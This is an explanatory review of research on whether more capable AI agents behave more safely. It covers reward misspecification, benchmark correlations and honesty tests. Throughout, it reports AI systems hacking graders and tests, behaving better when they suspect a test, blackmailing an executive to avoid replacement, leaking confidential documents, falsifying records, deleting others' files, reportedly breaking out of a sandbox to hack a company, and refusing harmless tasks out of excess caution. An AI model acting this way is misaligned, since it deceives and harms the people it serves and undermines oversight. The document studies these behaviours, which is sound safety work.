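The observation result is weak evidence that better knowledge makes an agent less safe, because the effect was small and came from a single task. The proxy already counted infections and the severity of restrictions, and the true reward added only their political cost. So the lower true reward doesn't mean that more people fell ill.

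Network size had a larger effect, but a larger network may predict better, plan better or both, and the experiment can't show which. A lower true reward also didn't always mean less safety. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. They scored worse because the true reward counted the cost of treatment, although the patient was arguably safer. Some flawed rewards also did no damage. When the researchers rewarded the *Riverraid* agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game.

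### Sudden changes in behavior

As networks grew, the true reward sometimes dropped abruptly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic task, the drop came when the networks became large enough to learn to stop cars on the ramp instead of merging them.

A gradual improvement in skill can cause a sudden change in behavior because merging and stopping are separate strategies. A network that merges a little better improves both rewards. But once a network learns that stopping earns more proxy reward, it switches to stopping, and in the invented example the average trip jumps from 120 seconds to 150. An engineer who tested only smaller networks would have expected further improvement, and one who watched only the proxy reward would have seen it rise as usual. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed comparing a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one, and tested some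 simple detectors.

Small language models show a similar pattern during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that can earn reward by cheating on coding tasks. When cheating began, the true reward leveled off in two models and fell in two others.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that this kind of loss is inevitable under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a person cares about several goods and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A robot has an objective that covers only some of these goods, and it keeps improving its score on those.

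Suppose a warehouse manager cares about moving parcels and about clearing spills off the walkways. A robot has ten hours a day to divide between them, $x$ on parcels and $y$ on spills, and the manager's utility is

$$U = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y \le 10$$

Because of the logarithms, each extra hour on a job is worth less than the one before. The robot's reward counts only parcels, so the robot keeps moving hours from spills to parcels.

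| Hours on parcels | Hours on spills | Manager's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The manager benefits at first, so an early trial would make the reward look sound. Past the midpoint, each further increase in parcels does more harm than good.

The theorem's main condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states of the world that are at least as good as $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing any good far enough in either direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, as long as an omitted good can fall far enough, this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. In practice, an omitted good may not be able to fall that far. For example, if a rule reserved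 two hours a day for spills, the robot could never leave the manager worse off than at the start.

The theorem is about how far the robot optimizes its objective, and a better world model can help it optimize further. A robot that didn't know how to move more parcels might stop at five hours of each, which would keep the walkways clear. The sales program has the same problem, since it mis-sells once it can tell which buyers are gullible.

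One remedy is to require the robot to leave unchanged everything that its objective omits. Any increase in its score is then a real improvement. In the warehouse, though, the robot couldn't improve anything, because all ten hours are already in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the set of things to protect is large and unknown. A better world model should help, because a robot can't avoid side effects that it fails to predict.

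The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. When the robot spends two hours on parcels and eight on spills, an extra hour on parcels is worth more, so the manager rewards parcels. At five hours each, she stops. This works if the robot doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted goods and changes things slowly compared with how often she checks, so a faster robot needs more frequent supervision. Without the assumption about waste, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit.

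The peer review summary for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) was favorable but included a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. Real agents often stop optimizing well before the extreme, and their designers usually notice some omissions from the reward. The theorem still explains why a reward that worked for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one.

### How often current models cheat

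Reward hacking is when an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly. Some comparisons suggest that more capable models do this more. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88%.

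Reinforcement learning seems to be part of the reason. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was trained from with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive but warns against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between models.

Other results show the opposite pattern. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and used no exploits, while the older GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% and used exploits in 0.9%. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in 21 games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won often and cheated little. That paper also found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its cheating in another.

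The most recent independent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give results for some other models.

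| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models now cheat least on this test, but the differences between developers are so large that capability is unlikely to be the main cause. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from tests of computer hacking skills. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat by going beyond what the rules allowed, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

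Much of this cheating harms nobody, so these rates don't directly measure safety, but some of it does cause damage. Faisal writes that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a security test.

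### What reduced the cheating

A more capable model may cheat less often simply because it can do more tasks honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 coding tasks and found that more of them tended to cheat on harder tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* likewise says that cheating is common on very difficult work and that models often don't disclose it.

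Impossible tasks remove this advantage, since no model can do them honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the safety tests that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the rate fell from 24.0% for Opus 4.6 to 13.3% for Mythos Preview. At least part of the improvement must therefore have another cause, most likely training.

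In September 2026, OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to changes in training that ranged from the choice of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. Because OpenAI made several changes together, outsiders can't tell which ones mattered.

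A model may also cheat less because it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, a model that better understands its situation can look safer in tests than it is in use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning the answers in advance but not from noticing that they are being tested.

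### Knowing what the designers meant

A natural reply is that a system that understands people better should also understand what its designers meant. The merging car had no concept of a commute, but a language model can easily explain why parking on the ramp defeats the purpose. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, such a system could fill in the goods its designers forgot to mention.

The reply is right about a system whose objective refers to what people want. If an assistant's objective is to do what Alice would want, what it learns about her makes it more useful to her. But if its objective is to get five stars from Alice, the same knowledge helps it find out that she gives five stars to any confident answer, though it may also have learned that she would prefer a correct one.

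Stating the intention can reduce cheating by current models but doesn't eliminate it. A prompt that discouraged hacking cut Claude Mythos Preview's cheating from 37.5% to 20.0% on impossible coding problems and from 13.3% to 3.8% on impossible computer tasks. Opus 4.6 improved less on the coding problems, and its cheating on the computer tasks rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Mythos Preview, the newer model, may have understood the prompt better, or Anthropic may have trained it to give such prompts more weight.

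Some cheating may be an honest misunderstanding that better knowledge could correct. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. But in other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Training can reward a model for ignoring an intention that it understands. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an OpenAI audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, which found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features that the task description never mentioned. If a developer trained on 1,000 tasks with the same share of flawed tests, a model that perfectly followed each description would pass 812. A model that also worked out the unmentioned requirements could pass all 1,000, so training would favor it. A weak model couldn't guess those requirements, so it would have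 little to gain from trying. Correcting the tests would remove the reward for guessing, whatever the model knew about the developer's intentions.

An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to changing only what an agent knows. Agents running on six frontier models worked in teams, with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated if the record was empty, and 94% cheated if it showed a teammate's accepted cheat. Learning something true about their grader made the agents behave worse. But information about the grader can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that was labeled as rejected.

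## Language-model agents that know a risk and take it

In AISI's tests, some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. An agent with access to someone's files or email can do more damage, and may be just as able to explain why it shouldn't. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how far nine language models act on what they know about such risks.

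### Three tests from each episode

Suppose a user with a nearly full disk asks an agent to free up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Tang and colleagues turned each episode like this into three tests. In the knowledge test, a model must judge whether the deletion is risky from a short summary of the situation and the action. In the identification test, it must judge whether there is a risk from the full log, which contains the user's request, the agent's commands and the computer's output. In the execution test, it takes over from the agent just before the deletion and decides what to do next, without being asked about risk.

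The episodes came from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the software tools, so no real files are affected. Tang and colleagues ran several agents on its 144 tasks and collected 934 episodes. A language model picked out 524 that contained a risky action. After removing near-duplicates and checking the rest by hand, the researchers kept 328.

The nine models passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests, 60.3% to 88.4% of the identification tests, and 4.8% to 25.6% of the execution tests. The table gives rounded results for six of the models.

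| Model | Knows the action is risky | Identifies the risk in the log | Acts safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 88% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99% | 77% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 60% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 81% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 88% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 85% | 8% |

Among the nine models tested, the more capable ones did not have a smaller gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it. The correlation between this gap and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was −0.06. With so few models, the true correlation could be well above or below zero.

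### How much of the gap is real

The execution scores are low partly because the test covers only points where an earlier agent took a risky action. The grader found such an action in 56% of the original 934 episodes, and the test leaves out the other 44%. The model also has to continue from the earlier agent's steps, which may already have been careless.

The identification scores are probably too high. Every episode was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" when asked about risk would have scored 100%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, identified far more of the risks than GPT-4 did, which may reflect a readiness to say yes more than good judgment. We can't tell without harmless episodes for comparison.

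The pass mark was also strict, but a more lenient one would not have closed the gap. A language model graded each action from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.27 over all its runs, and 18.3% of them scored 3, so the rest must have averaged about 0.9. The grader therefore scored most of its failures well below a pass.

### Two remedies that left the model unchanged

Tang and colleagues first added safety guidelines to the agent's instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 18.3% to 55.2%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6% to 69.2%. Weaker models gained less. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate, for example, rose from 8.5% to 26.8%.

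They also tried a separate checking step. After the agent proposes an action, the same underlying model rewrites the episode as a general description, similar to the summaries in the knowledge test, and judges whether the action is risky. If so, the agent has to propose something else. In one case, an agent was about to send out financial data. A checker given the raw log flagged the range of dates, but when given the general description, it flagged that the user had never agreed to share sensitive information.

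With this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 79.6% of the execution tests and GPT-4o-mini passed 71.6%. The agents didn't become safer just by doing nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.99 to 1.52 with the guidelines and to 1.45 with the check.

Neither remedy changed the model's weights, so the improvement can't have come from teaching it new facts about the world. The guidelines may have reminded the agent of risks or made safety a larger part of its objective, and the experiment can't show which. The check changed how the agent chooses actions by making it answer a question about risk before it acts. It relied only on the model's assessment of the action, without simulating what the action would do.

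### Newer models on similar tests

The models that Tang and colleagues tested are now old. The closest later study, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), took 157 recorded episodes of ordinary tool use, cut each one at a dangerous point, and varied the circumstances to make 1,249 test cases. Each of 20 models then wrote its next thought and action.

Agents acted unsafely more often when they had no safe way to do what the user had asked. A request to switch off the devices in a house, for example, might cover the refrigerator and a security camera. If the wording allows the agent to leave those on, it can comply safely. If not, it has to object, ask, or suggest an alternative. The most capable group, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases with a safe way to comply and 27% to 40% of cases without one. Ordinary open-weight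 models, whose weights anyone can download, acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of cases with no safe way to comply.

Even 40% is far below the failure rates of 74% or more that Tang and colleagues found, but the newer test is also easier. Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested in both, failed 92% of the earlier execution tests, while no open-weight model in *AURA-Eval* acted unsafely in more than 83% of even the harder cases. The *AURA-Eval* grading is also imperfect, since its language-model judges agreed with people about an action's safety in 79% of the cases that people checked.

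*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) separates failures to notice a risk from failures to act on it. The researchers collected 263 risky "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that users download to extend an agent, and gave each agent a harmless task that called for one of them. They recorded whether the agent did something unsafe and whether it warned the user. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of runs with a warning where the agent took the risk anyway.

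| Model | Unsafe without a warning | Unsafe despite a warning | Risk taken when the agent warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 3.0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 2.7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6% | 8.0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.1% | 7.2% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 4.2% | 21% |

The gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it seems to have narrowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned about far more risks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it went on to take about half as large a share of the risks it had warned about. Most of the remaining unsafe runs contained no warning, although an agent may notice a risk without reporting it. Some warnings came only after the agent had done the damage. None of these studies includes the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

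### Agents that carry on regardless

A computer-use agent works through the screen, with a mouse and keyboard. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, use "blind goal-directedness" for such an agent's tendency to pursue a task whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible. They wrote 90 tasks of three kinds. Some looked harmless until the agent opened a file. In one, a user asked the agent to post a document's text as a comment, but the text was a violent threat. Others left out something important. In one of these, a user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contained two scripts, one of which deleted everything. The rest were contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them.

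Averaged over nine models, the agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks and finished it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 95.5%. Llama 3.2 11B set out to do it in 88.8% of tasks but finished it in only 17.7%, so its lack of skill made it look safer. A more skilled version with the same tendency to carry on would do more damage.

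These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use, because Shayegani and colleagues revised the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behavior. Some failures also hurt nobody, such as trying to crop an image to a negative size. The language-model judge agreed with people on about 94% of labels, but the check covered only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1.

Asking agents to consider safety and context, and to pause to reflect before each step, cut the rate from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. These instructions also produced some of the clearest cases of an agent ignoring its own advice. On the contradictory task about file permissions, o4-mini wrote that the requested setting was insecure and named a safer one. It then described what to do next if the user still wanted to proceed, and entered the insecure command without waiting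 for an answer. In a chat window, the same reply would have been a reasonable warning followed by a command the user could choose to run.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 models would do something they recognized as wrong if it served their goals. In the best-known scenario, a model is instructed to promote American interests while managing email for a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon with a system that has different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did with that prompt.

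Many models described the ethical problem with blackmail before going ahead. Grok 3 Beta called using the executive's affair "risky and unethical" but thought it might be the most effective way to force a delay. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, even though the emails still revealed the affair.

In a related scenario, Anthropic kept the model the same and changed its goal. Claude Opus 4 faced no threat to itself but could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal. It leaked them in 84% of runs when told to promote individual autonomy, 57% when told to serve American interests, and 2% when told to put ethical principles first. The opposing company's plans changed along with the goal, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a difference this large is strong evidence that the goal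 mattered.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had built the scenarios to leave no good alternative and had adjusted the prompts to make Claude models misbehave. It knew of no case of such behavior in real use. The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Suspecting a test therefore seems to have made the model behave better, although what a model writes may not reflect what drives its choice.

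Later Claude models stopped blackmailing in these tests. The Jerusalem Post reports perfect scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a general change, because Anthropic had trained that model on similar dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5's score is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had not trained it on such dilemmas.

New scenarios still produce failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put agents on the laptop of a fictional founder who had paid himself $35,000 while closing his company and wanted to hide the payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records for him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they had used only some of the models to search for failures.

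### Why agents take risks they know about

One possible explanation is that the agent doesn't consider the risk while it is working. Another is that it considers the risk but gives the task more weight. A third is that training taught it to be cautious in conversation but not in action. The third explanation is about the problem's origin, so it is compatible with either of the others.

Agents seem to take many unsafe actions in routine work because they forget the risk. In *AURA-Eval*, unsafe actions most often occurred when the agent didn't mention the risk in its thought and then did what the user asked. Liu and colleagues also tested a safety guide. When agents could choose whether to open it, Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe runs fell only from 20.5% to 16.3%, since an agent that hasn't noticed a danger has little reason to look for advice. Loading the guide in advance cut them to 7.2%, but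 it also made the four models tested with the guide overcautious on an average of 22.5% of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when the guide was optional.

A better world model could help with this kind of failure. The agent cleaning the disk knows that deleting important files is bad, but it hasn't found out whether these files are important. An agent that predicted it might be deleting someone's only copy would have a reason to check first.

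*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between an option that met a business target but harmed people and a safe one that missed the target. The options stated the harm, so forgetting can't explain the results. GPT-4o took the safe option 44% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, although models' ratings of the harm matched people's. GPT-5 took it in about 88% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 96%. But Claude Sonnet 4 also gave up the target in most cases where the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects, so it may have been avoiding anything that sounded like harm.

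Performance targets have a similar effect on agents that carry out tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on jobs in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a target. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Models often judged their own runs unethical afterward. Newer versions did worse than their predecessors in four model families and better in five.

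In one of these runs, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. Another 25 had a lab result of 10.5, just over the limit of 10. The agent decided without evidence that those results were probably typing errors and replaced them with lower ones. The objective seems to have distorted the agent's beliefs, so asking about them would not have shown whether it had misjudged the facts or ignored them.

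The best evidence about training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which reports that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude therefore relied on what it had learned from ordinary text and treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. This would help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 chose the safe option in 96% of the *ManagerBench* questions but blackmailed the executive in 79% of Anthropic's runs, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

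Kutasov and colleagues then retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios of this type. The rate was 22% before retraining. It fell only to 15% after training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a similar temptation. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

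Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well with 1/28 as much text. The conversations involved no tools and no temptation for the AI itself, so caution learned in conversation can carry over to action. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

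Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. Training on a wider range of situations therefore seems to make models cautious in more situations. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a narrow range of dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

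## Do more capable models score better on safety tests

Researchers can test whether safety generally rises with capability by scoring dozens of language models on both and computing the correlation. The result depends heavily on which safety test they use. Some popular tests mostly measure knowledge, so more capable models do better on them.

### One number for capability

The founding study is by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning, and used principal component analysis to turn each model's 12 results into a single capability score. The method rescales each benchmark so that its scores average zero and have the same spread. It then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled results, with one row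 per model, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then model $i$ has

$$\text{Capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Suppose we test four models on two capability benchmarks and get the invented results below. When scores on two benchmarks tend to rise together, the method gives both benchmarks an equal weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$. Model D is 1.34 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 1.60 above in math, so its capability score is $(1.34 + 1.60)/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.08.

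| Model | Knowledge | Math | Capability score | Avoids common myths | Resists flattering the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | −1.71 | 45% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 30% | −0.32 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 20% | −0.06 | 60% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 60% | 2.08 | 75% | 50% |

The last two columns are safety tests. To compare them with capability, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

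$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On the myths test, only A and B swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. On the flattery test, A moves from last place to first and D from first to last, so the correlation is −0.8.

In the real data, the single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results. It is a fair summary of general ability but a poor measure of world modeling, because none of the 12 benchmarks tests whether a model can predict the effects of its own actions. A correlation between this score and safety test results is therefore only indirect evidence about how better world modeling affects safety.

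### What rises with capability and what falls

Ren and colleagues oriented every safety test so that a higher score means safer. The table gives some of their correlations for chat models.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer ("alignment") | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
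| Robustness to a fixed set of tricky questions | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding harm in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, the first four tests are hard to distinguish from capability tests.

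ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI records how morally it acts in a game. More capable models did better on ETHICS but not on MACHIAVELLI, much like the agents that could identify a risk but took it anyway. More capable models also flattered users more, perhaps because flattery requires working out what a user wants to hear.

The weapons result follows from the scoring. A model loses points for every dangerous question it answers correctly, so a knowledgeable model will score badly unless its developers have removed that knowledge. The test measures what someone else could do with the model, not how safely an agent acts.

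For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depends on the formula. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had one of 0.20. The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, and it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = (\text{calibration error})^2 + \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

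Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A strong model that is right 95% of the time but always claims 85% confidence scores 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.06. On a calibration test that uses Brier scores, the strong model gets the better score despite being worse calibrated.

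Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general capability closely. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

A test that tracks capability can still measure something that matters for safety. In the same study, image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.98 with their ordinary accuracy. Improvement on ImageNet-A is therefore not a safety advance separate from capability, but a self-driving car that misreads fewer unusual scenes should have fewer collisions. Ren and colleagues write that if a correlated benchmark captures a real safety property, more capable models will probably have more of it, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that scaling won't solve.

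The complaint is therefore mostly about who deserves credit. If a test measures safety, a high correlation between capability and test scores suggests that more capable models are safer. It is doubtful that TruthfulQA measures safety, because a model that has learned which popular beliefs are false will score well even if it would lie when it had a reason to.

### Believing the truth and telling it

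In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured lying separately from inaccuracy. For each of 1,500 facts, they pressured a model to state something false, and separately asked it about the same fact several times in a neutral way. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is false.

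Suppose a model has to write a press statement for a phone maker that wants to deny a battery recall. The model has lied if it denies the recall in the statement but acknowledges it when asked neutrally. If it denies the recall both times because it has never heard of it, it is wrong but honest.

Lying was common among the 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases, GPT-4o in 45% and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 0.87 and −0.60).

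The negative figure may overstate how much dishonesty increases with scale. Ren and colleagues don't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, so a model that knows less has fewer chances to be counted as lying. For example, a small model that has beliefs about half of the facts and lies about 60% of those has a lie rate of 30%. A large model that has beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies about 40% of those has a lie rate of 36%, even though it lies less often when it has a belief.

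Some of the lies also result from following instructions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure used in the benchmark, including one where the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. A model that follows instructions better will lie more often in that case, and those lies are partly due to its objective. Even so, honesty did not rise with accuracy, as it should have if greater knowledge made models honest.

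### Later studies disagree

Most later studies find little or no relationship between capability and safe behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous options, found a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety scores and Chatbot Arena ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had high ratings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the least safe models and Claude Sonnet 4 was safer than most of its rivals. Tang and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of −0.06 for agents.

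*ELBench* (2026), a test of models for use in education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability. It covered only nine models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4. Six of the nine had indistinguishable overall scores, but their safety scores differed by up to 19.5 points.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how misleading a small sample can be. With seven models, two agent-safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behavior and refusing to do harm, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

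They also found that the choice of metric can make a safety score correlate with capability. In a test called R-Judge, models judge whether recorded agent runs are unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, but the share of harmless runs that models correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. Recognizing harmless runs counts so little toward the headline score that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

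Another test, AgentHarm, can make a weak agent look safe. It measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets some of the same credit as one that refuses. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the 18 models, but when it judged recorded runs, it recognized only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless.

In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, models with higher combined scores for knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in scenarios like Anthropic's (−0.44 across 21 models). All of those models came out in 2024 or 2025, before Claude models stopped blackmailing in such tests, so the negative correlation may not hold for current models.

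The disagreement arises partly because "safety" covers many different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same safety label often rank models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company may report progress on bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

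### Newer models also get more safety training

A correlation can mislead even when both tests are good, because developers usually improve capability and safety training together. Suppose a company releases two models in each of two years, with these invented scores:

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Older, small | 30 | 80 |
| Older, large | 40 | 76 |
| Newer, small | 50 | 92 |
| Newer, large | 60 | 88 |

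Across all four models, capability and safety correlate at 0.6. But in each year the larger model is less safe, and the overall rise comes entirely from whatever changed between the years. A researcher with only the pooled figures would think capability improves safety when it reduces it.

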